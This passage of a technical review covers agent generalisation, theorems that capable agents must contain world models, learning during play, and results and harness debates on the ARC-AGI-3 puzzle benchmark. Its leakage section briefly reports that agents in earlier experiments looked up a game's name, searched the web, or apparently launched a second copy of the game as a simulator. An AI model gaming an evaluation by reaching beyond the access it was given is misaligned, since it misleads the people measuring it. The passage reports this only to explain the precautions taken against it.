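The first 35 worlds raised both scores by more than the next 240. Scores were still improving at 275 worlds, but the number of training tasks grew along with the number of apps, so the results do not show that variety caused the improvement. A fair comparison would need the same number of tasks spread over fewer apps.

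Skill with an interface may also transfer less easily between apps than between games, because games share the same keyboard and mouse while each app has its own commands. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested two language models trained on recordings of successful episodes in SciWorld, a text-based science environment. It replaced familiar terms in the interface with synonyms or arbitrary symbols and left the tasks unchanged. Both models did worse with the changed interface, and the gap persisted throughout eight passes over the training data. The models had partly learned the wording of the commands instead of what the commands do. Training with several names for the same command might prevent this, for much the same reason that moving the coin in CoinRun helped.

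### Is there a threshold?

A network might memorise its training tasks when there are few of them, but learn a general method once their number passes a threshold. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports such a threshold in a simple mathematical setting.

Each task is a hidden list of numbers $w$. The network gets examples $(x_i, y_i)$, in which $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Its weights stay fixed, so it must infer the task from the examples alone. Training uses $M$ tasks, with each $w$ drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.

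There are two sensible ways to estimate $w$. A network that has memorised the training tasks can average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m \cdot x_i)^2\right).$$

This is the best possible method if the task is certain to be one of the $M$ training tasks. The alternative allows for any $w$. If $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ holds the outputs and each number in $w$ has a prior variance of 1, it is ridge regression:

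$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

With few training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method and could not solve new tasks. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, it behaved much like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible. The memorising method does better than ridge regression on the training tasks, so the network that generalised scored slightly below the best possible on those tasks.

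The results for agents show no such sharp change. In CoinRun, success on new levels rose gradually with the number of training levels. *Terrarium*'s scores also climbed steadily, and WARC's error levelled off without any sudden improvement. However, these experiments used only a few training set sizes, and an average over many skills could hide a sudden change in each one.

Agents may need only a few examples from each environment if they train on enough environments. *GameSmith* (2026) trained language models on recorded play from 29 families of generated games and tested them on reasoning problems. The average score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 with about 1,000 recorded games and then stayed flat. By then, the model scored higher than one trained on the smaller set of games from SPIRAL, an earlier method.

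Even then, the additional games helped only where they exercised new skills. SPIRAL's games had already taught one of the models to make deductions and keep track of a changing situation, and training on the generated games made it slightly worse at both. Its mathematics score rose by 6.1 points, probably because the new betting and bargaining games require arithmetic. On three other models, the generated games improved every group of skills. This difference depends on which skills the games require and what the model can already do, so the number of games would not predict it.

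The regression threshold has a similar limit, because all the tasks, including the new ones, come from the same distribution and follow the same kind of rule. A network past the threshold can handle a line it has never seen, but if it has learned ridge regression, it will still fit a straight line to data that follow a curve.

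## Whether a general agent must have a model of its environment

The regression network could solve new tasks once it had learned a general method instead of a list of answers. To handle new goals and conditions, an agent may likewise have to know what its actions do rather than rely only on practised reactions.

Researchers call such knowledge a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Here it means an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$. A model-based agent such as DreamerV3 explicitly learns to predict what its actions will do. A model-free agent such as DQN learns which actions lead to high reward and has no separate part that predicts their effects.

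Two theorems show that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would act can work out a model of its environment. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), applies to agents that cope with changes to their environment. The second, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), applies to agents that can reach many goals in an environment that stays the same.

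### The case for acting without a model

Early AI researchers often gave their programs hand-designed representations of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that these were ineffective and unnecessary, because "the world is its own best model". A robot that keeps looking at the room can react to what is there, even when an internal map would be out of date. Richard Sutton later argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that attempts to build in engineers' knowledge reliably lose to methods that use computing power to learn and search. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, point out that neither argument rules out a model that the agent learns implicitly.

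Gato and several later robot policies handle many tasks without an explicit model, and Richens and colleagues accept this as support for Brooks's view. Accurate models of real systems are also hard to learn, and errors in a model limit any agent that plans with it. However, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the position of the pieces internally. When researchers edited that representation, the network's predictions changed to match.

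The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that at least one optimal controller chooses its action from the state by a fixed rule. A controller that always takes the same action fits that description, so the theorem does not prove that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, although people often cite it as proof of this.

### What long goals require

The 2025 theorem concerns a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without a reward. It makes these assumptions:

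- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Many games break this assumption, since a player can die or waste the only key.
- The agent observes the whole state and follows a deterministic policy.

Each goal is a sequence of conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A cleaning robot's goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also include alternative sequences, and its depth is the number of conditions in the longest one.

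The agent must have a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$, meaning its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If an ideal agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for $n > 1$, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

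$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the estimated and true probabilities. On the right, $P_{ss'}(a)(1-P_{ss'}(a))$ is largest when the true probability is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. The error limit falls as the agent masters deeper goals (larger $n$) or fails less often (smaller $\delta$).

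The limit applies to the absolute error, so the agent does not need to know about rare events. It can treat something that happens 1% of the time as impossible and still do well on goals of moderate depth.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and the agent can always close the gate and return to the lever. An experimenter who has never seen the lever pulled can recover that probability by querying the agent's policy.

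1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In one, it must start with a particular action, then pull the lever 10 times and have the gate open at most $k$ times. In the other, it must start with a different action and have the gate open more than $k$ times.
2. Look at the policy's first action, which reveals the alternative it has chosen. The agent doesn't need to carry out the rest.
3. Raise $k$ from 0 and find the first value, $k^*$, at which the agent chooses "at most $k$".
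4. Estimate the probability as $k^*/10$.

The agent cannot influence whether the gate opens on a given pull, so its best chance of achieving each alternative can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of openings in 10 pulls.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
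| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches at 7, so the estimate is 0.7. An agent that wrongly believed the gate opened 40% of the time would switch at 4 and try for at most four openings, which happens less than 5% of the time. An agent with a low failure rate cannot make such mistakes.

The estimate is exact here partly by luck, because an agent would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.68. A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, with one condition for the opening action and two for each pull. For an optimal agent, the theorem then limits the error to about 0.145, or about 0.046 with 100 pulls. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch at 6, 7 or 8 in the 10-pull example, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

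Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The agent only needs to be competent at the goals used in these questions, not at every goal of the same depth.

### One-step goals and single objectives

An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If a lever opens a gate 70% of the time and a button opens it 20% of the time, the agent should pull the lever. It should do the same if the figures are 90% and 80%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities.

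Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without having learned anything about the size of any particular transition probability. Their proof uses environments where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Deeper goals avoid this problem because changing $k$ makes the agent compare the same probability with many different thresholds.

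An agent with a single long-term objective also needs far less than a full model. Harwood and colleagues assume that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely at first. They show that a policy that is optimal for one reward then gives exactly $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the same environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore act optimally for one objective without knowing much about what would happen if it acted differently.

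### Testing the recovery procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of increasing length.

| Training steps | Mean error, goal-length setting 10 | Mean error, setting 50 | Mean error, setting 600 |
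|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals made the recovered model much more accurate only when the agent was well trained. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low.

However, these model-based agents each learned an explicit model from experience and used it to choose actions. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from the policy alone, even when the agent is imperfect. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would have a model of its environment.

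### What changes to the environment require

The 2024 theorem is about causal models. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when someone changes one of them. For example, it can predict that pushing up a barometer's needle will not stop the rain, even though low readings and rain go together.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. Before the decision, someone may change the environment by forcing a variable to a value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

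If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its policies determine the exact causal model of all the variables that influence its utility, including ones it cannot observe. If its regret is small instead of zero, the policies determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

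The proof again looks for the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose 80% of patients have a disease, and a doctor who cannot examine them scores a point for each correct guess. A treatment then cures a randomly chosen share $q$ of all patients. The doctor should switch from guessing "ill" to guessing "healthy" once $q$ exceeds 0.375, because $0.8(1-q)$ is then below 0.5. Someone who knew only this switching point could calculate the original rate as $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes how this extends to a network of causes. The agent must know what affects its utility, what affects those things, and so on.

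Richens and Everitt's theorem holds for almost all environments in which changes can alter the best decision. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average. They also recovered causal models from simulated policies in 1,000 random environments, but each environment had only two hidden variables, both with two possible values.

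A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision cannot change the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which rules out almost every game. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and applied the result to sequences of decisions with partial observations.

Together, the two theorems imply that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. A transition model can include the joint probability of tomorrow's barometer reading and tomorrow's rain without specifying which affects the other. That is enough to plan for any goal while the barometer works normally. But once someone tampers with the needle, the agent has to know the direction of causation, just as the stealth-game agent had to know that the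 crouching icon did not cause crouching.

### Objections and extensions

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the 2025 theorem feel unnatural. Few people, for example, would ask an agent to open a gate at most six times in ten pulls. They also note that succeeding at those goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, which brings the theorem's assumption close to its conclusion. Richens and colleagues suggest that other sets of simple tasks would probably also work, but have not identified which everyday tasks would.

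*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that somewhat simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. With the gate that opens 70% of the time, ten openings in a row (2.8%) are slightly more likely than three failures in a row (2.7%), but less likely than two (9%). As before, the point at which the agent's preference changes indicates the probability that the gate opens.

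Cifuentes also extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Without that condition, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, which would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing.

The extension to partial observability covers even an agent that sees nothing. The goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline, so the agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action, and can then act at random until it has made all the required attempts. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long, and that an agent with goals defined by its observations need not know the hidden dynamics.

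*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average regret, which is easier to measure in a real agent. The guarantee then covers only the average error in the recovered probabilities, so an agent could be badly wrong about one lever and still satisfy the guarantee. Part of the limit on this error depends on the average regret and does not shrink as the goals get longer.

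For partially observed environments, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. An even-odds bet shows only whether an event is more likely than not, so an agent can make the same choice whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Bets against lotteries with many different odds recover the probability itself. Nayebi also proves that an agent needs memory if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. If no test depends on the difference between two histories, the agent doesn't need to remember it.

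### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. No real network could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. A compact agent would therefore probably have to compute its answers from some knowledge of the environment's dynamics, but the theorem doesn't establish what form that knowledge takes.

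*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a stronger result that some alignment researchers hope for. It would show that a system that can steer distant parts of the world towards a small set of outcomes very probably has an internal model and a search process. John Wentworth was working towards such a theorem but had not proved one when the post appeared.

Richens and colleagues summarise their result as "No model-free path to general agents", and argue that it removes a key motivation for model-free methods. They are right that model-free training doesn't let a general agent avoid the difficulty of learning how its environment works. But the result doesn't show that an agent needs a separate model, or that model-free training cannot produce a general agent. If such training did produce one, the theorem would imply that its policy contained a model implicitly. The forward-backward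 agents described earlier are an intermediate case, since they predict which states a policy will visit but have no step-by-step simulator.

### Whether training will find the model

Both theorems assume an agent that already generalises, so they don't show that any training method will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if several fit its training data. For example, without further assumptions, no number of records of barometer readings and rain can show which causes the other, but records collected after someone has changed the weather or the barometer might.

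In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), experiments with simulated groups of agents suggest that the data can matter more than building in the correct causal structure. When networks could observe everything and trained on matched data, those given the correct causal graph predicted unfamiliar situations no better than those without it. The graph helped when observations were incomplete or the layout changed. Interventions in the training data helped the networks generalise to larger groups, but learning a robust causal model from correlated, low-level sensor data with few interventions was practically intractable.

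Some environments are too complex or unpredictable for an agent to learn an accurate model in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that in such environments an agent is not guaranteed to reach goals that take many steps unless it learns while acting in them. The same applies to a game whose rules the agent has never encountered, and some agents write their own model of the rules as they play.

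## Working out the rules of a new environment during play

An agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment has to learn during play what its actions do. Agents usually learn through changes to their weights, but an agent with frozen weights can also learn if it remembers what has happened and uses that memory to choose its actions.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of four doors. The agent has four attempts and opens one door on each, and the prize stays in the same place. Without memory, the agent has a one in four chance each time, so it collects one prize on average. With memory, it can open a new door each time until it finds the prize and then keep going back, without any change to its weights. It is equally likely to first find the prize on any of the four attempts, so it collects 4, 3, 2 or 1 prizes, which is 2.5 on average.

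### RL² and AdA

In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues described a way to train such an agent in a paper called *RL²*. Their policy is a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers $h$ from each step to the next as its memory:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t, o_t, a_t, r_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reward. Training repeats three steps:

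1. Draw an environment $M$ at random and clear the memory.
2. Let the agent play $n$ episodes in it. The environment resets after each episode, but the memory does not.
3. Adjust the weights $\theta$ to increase $\mathbb{E}_M\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n\right]$, the expected total return over all $n$ episodes.

The prize is behind a different door in each new environment, so the weights can store a way of finding it but not its location. Later episodes count towards the total reward, so the agent can increase that total by spending an early episode exploring. The name refers to the two levels of learning. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network, whose memory then works as a fast reinforcement learning algorithm.

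The trained network performed almost as well on new slot-machine problems as algorithms that theorists had designed for them. In a 3D maze, it usually reached the target faster on its second attempt, though it sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again.

In 2023, DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* applied the idea on a much larger scale with an agent called AdA. AdA trained in a version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched. AdA had several tries at each task and used a transformer to look back over the earlier ones. It could use the first try to discover which objects combined and later tries to combine them directly. On held-out tasks designed by hand, AdA improved over a handful of tries at roughly the same pace as human players.

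AdA did better with larger networks, longer memories, and a pool of training tasks that grew from hundreds of millions to tens of billions. However, XLand's hidden rules were all of a similar kind, so AdA had been trained to discover rules much like those in the test.

General-purpose language models have had no such practice in XLand, but they can also learn from their context, which is the text and images in their current input. Since March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 has been the main test of whether they can learn a game this way.

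### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid moves until the agent acts.

The instructions tell the agent that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers, so the agent gets no on-screen prompts like those that helped SIMA 2 in The Gunk. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones in new layouts.

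Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. To set the human baseline for a level, the designers ranked everyone who completed it by how many actions each person took and used the upper median, for example the third best of five.

The score compares the agent's actions with that baseline. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

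$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human median, so any slower solution scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

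$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

An agent that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels therefore scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A typical person scores well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who never completed the level and squaring penalises those who were slow. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

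### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Only 25 of the games are public. The main leaderboard uses 55 others, which the foundation keeps private and considers harder. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on it, 0.50%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled its developers because the model had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI traced much of the difficulty to the harness. A reasoning model generates private reasoning before it replies, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 frames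 would reach that limit.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, one to keep its private reasoning in the conversation and the other, compaction, to replace a conversation that had grown too long with a summary. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model selects. It scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

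ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The table gives the main results, and its December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
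| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

Preserving the reasoning matters so much because the weights are frozen. Everything the model has learned about a game is in its context, just as everything an RL² agent has learned is in $h$. Clearing $h$ before each attempt would return the RL² agent to a one in four chance of finding the prize. The Standard harness discards less because it keeps the model's notes, but the model can use an insight later only if it wrote it down. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model takes notes.

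Astra took unusually good notes. ARC Prize found that it wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Losing the reasoning also raised the cost. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 with the Standard harness and 98.4% for $19,285 with the adapter. At the highest effort, the Standard score rose to 62.7% and the cost fell to $26,098, because the extra reasoning per move cost less than it saved by reducing the number of moves.

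### Writing the rules as a program

Some agents go beyond taking notes and write the game's rules as a program. They can run the program to predict what a plan would do without using any actions in the real game. The program is a world model that anyone can read, whereas the theorems on world models concern knowledge that may be implicit in a policy.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much this helps. The most elaborate of the agents works roughly as follows:

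1. The agent makes some moves, and the harness saves every action and the frame that followed.
2. It writes a Python program that reconstructs the starting position, applies the effect of each action and draws the resulting frame.
3. A checking program, the verifier, replays every recorded attempt inside the agent's program. After each action, the predicted frame must match the recorded one in all 4,096 cells.
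4. If a cell differs, the agent looks for the rule it has missed, changes the program and runs the verifier again.
5. At intervals, the harness prompts the agent to simplify the program, for example by replacing several special cases with one shared rule.
6. The agent writes a planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that completes the level inside the program. It then plays that sequence in the real game.

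Suppose the program has a rule that pressing "right" moves a blue block one cell to the right. The rule fits eleven recorded moves, but on the twelfth the block stayed where it was, beside a grey cell. Grey cells may be walls, or the block may be able to move only eleven times. Both rules reproduce the whole recording, so the verifier accepts either. The agent has to choose the more plausible rule or try a move that would tell them apart. A program that passes the replay test is consistent with past play, but it may still be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried.

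Rodionov compared this agent with three simpler versions. One kept only written notes, another added a program, and a third added the prompts to simplify that program. Each version played the 25 public games once in every setting. The table gives their average scores.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program with simplification | Program with simplification and verification |
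|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Verification scored highest in every row, though sometimes only narrowly, and used roughly two to three times as many tokens as notes alone. Requiring the agent to maintain a program did not reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.5 it lowered the score, perhaps because maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Using a better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than changing the method.

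The version with notes could still write and run short scripts, so the comparison tests whether an agent benefits from having to keep a working model of the whole game, rather than just from using code.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort and a slightly improved harness, the agent finished all 183 public levels using notes alone, taking 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Verification raised the score from 96.0 to 98.8 but used more than three times as many tokens. At the next lower effort, the agent left five levels unfinished with notes alone but finished them all with verification. A checked program seems to be most useful to an agent that would otherwise make mistakes.

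A program can also keep an agent stuck. In one run with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verifying agent scored 4.8 on a game where it scored between 47.6 and 100 in the other three settings. In another run, which Rodionov excluded after a computer restarted, the agent took 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. After repeated failures, a later version of the harness prompts the agent to look for evidence it has overlooked and form a new hypothesis.

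Keeping the raw history may be cheaper than maintaining a simulator. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 ARC Prize for papers with a system that records everything the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code. According to Strands Agents, a software project that built its own agent on this method, two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as the original system, with similar scores.

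### Notes or new weights

All of these agents store what they learn outside their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that does this without a frontier model. The agent is a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and it ran for nine hours on one graphics card with no internet connection. It tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then records the result. Its files hold confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and they remain available after the context fills up and is reset.

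This system never trained on the test games, and it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% in the final results. Faisal reports the final results separately, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. No single component explains the score, as the title of Frieder's paper suggests. One of the selected submissions also switched after six hours to weights from additional reinforcement learning, which did not use the test games either.

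The alternative is to keep training the network during the test, as WARC does after every move. To test how fast it learns, Onoda and colleagues identified 69 rules in 20 of the public games, such as a tile that rotates any object placed on it. As WARC went through recordings of people playing games it had not trained on, they measured how well it predicted the cells each rule changed. Accuracy over the whole frame would have been misleading, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of cells right.

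WARC counted as having learned a rule once its average accuracy on those cells reached 70% and stayed there. It learned only about one in five rules within 10 occurrences, half within 36, and 62% within 100.

WARC needed both pre-training and weight updates during the test. The full method failed to learn 31% of the rules, compared with 96% when its weights were frozen and 76% without pre-training. A version with a recurrent memory in place of weight updates failed to learn 86%. Each version of WARC had trained on only about 17 games, whereas AdA had practised on billions of tasks. A network probably needs far more variety than 17 games to learn how to use its memory for discovering rules, so this result does not necessarily contradict RL². Onoda and colleagues leave open whether more varied pre-training would make the recurrent version work.

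They also gave the language model Qwen3.8-Flash the frames and actions as text. It predicted the changes better than the other comparison methods but much worse than WARC. A model from the same family earned a high score in Frieder's system, where it had files and code, but working out a rule and writing a script to apply it is a different task from predicting thousands of cells directly from text.

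WARC's predictions were not enough for good play. Onoda and colleagues used them to guide a simple explorer, which tried the actions whose predicted results looked most novel. The explorer's score rose from 0.17 to 0.52 on the same 0 to 100 scale. With perfect predictions it would have scored only 1.44, and it failed to clear a single level in four of the 20 games. The explorer can notice new situations, but it cannot infer the game's goal. An agent sees the goal reached only once per level, and must then work out which feature of that moment mattered. Notes have an advantage here, since an agent can write down "the level ended when the two shapes matched" after a single example.

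These results don't show whether notes or weight updates are better in general, because WARC has 35 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Frieder's model. An agent could also use both methods.

### Does the success belong to the model or the harness?

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's near-perfect result to its harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games show how much a harness can change a score. The NVIDIA figure comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

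| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent, with a world model and memory | 85.1% |
| Rodionov's agent, notes only | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's agent, program with verification | 98.8% |

But the model matters just as much. With ARC Prize's basic harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in December, though nobody had added a strategy for the games to that harness. In Rodionov's experiments, scores for agents that kept only notes ranged from 34.2 with GPT-5.4 to 96.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the harness also changed slightly between those two runs.

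The Provider Adapter serves as a memory that gives Astra back its own reasoning, and it adds no information about the games or strategy for playing them. Constantin's headline is right that 99.9% doesn't come from the weights alone, but the understanding of the games came from the model. People who use Astra in a product with the same settings would benefit from this memory on other long tasks too.

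NVIDIA's designers gave their agent a 50-line skill file that sets out the method. Each batch of actions ends with a prediction, so every batch is also an experiment. Rodionov's prompts similarly tell the agent to maintain a model of the world. These are sensible general methods, but people supplied them, and a fairer test of the model alone would show whether it adopts them without being told. Astra's shorthand rules suggest that newer models increasingly adopt such methods on their own.

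Advice can also fit some games better than others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University, developed with knowledge of three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on a second game the score stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. That conclusion now looks too broad, although the evidence against it comes from public games. Rodionov's agents later completed every level of the second game with a newer model, using the same general prompts for all 25 games.

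### Whether the games leaked

The public games have been online since March 2026, and people can publish solutions to them, so a model released later may have been trained on them. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves.

Rodionov tried to keep this kind of knowledge out. The agents had no internet access, and nothing they could read mentioned ARC or the game's real name. These precautions followed earlier experiments in which agents found a game's name, searched the web, or apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator. Even so, a model could recognise a game from its appearance. In a similar case with the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the numbering.

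A developer can also pass knowledge of the public games to an agent by keeping the prompts and tools that worked on them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that this could apply to its own agent, and says that only the private games can show whether the agent's tools are general or fitted to the public games.

The scores of 99.9% and 100% come from private games, which differ from the public ones by design, so memorised solutions to public games cannot explain them. Models play these 55 private games through their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The competition uses another 55 games that are never sent to those servers, and entries run without internet access. Tufa Labs scored lower on these, at 72.56%, but its result is the most reliable evidence that an agent can work out games it has not been shown.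 The $700,000 prize for the first eligible entry to score 100% remains unclaimed.

Keeping the games private doesn't stop a developer from generating thousands of similar grid games and training a model on them, as AdA was trained on billions of XLand tasks. The model would still learn each new game's rules during play, but only after long practice at learning rules of that kind. Its success would be real generalisation to new games, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an environment unlike a grid puzzle.

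### What small turn-based games leave untested

ARC-AGI-3 removes several difficulties that agents face elsewhere. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize points out that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

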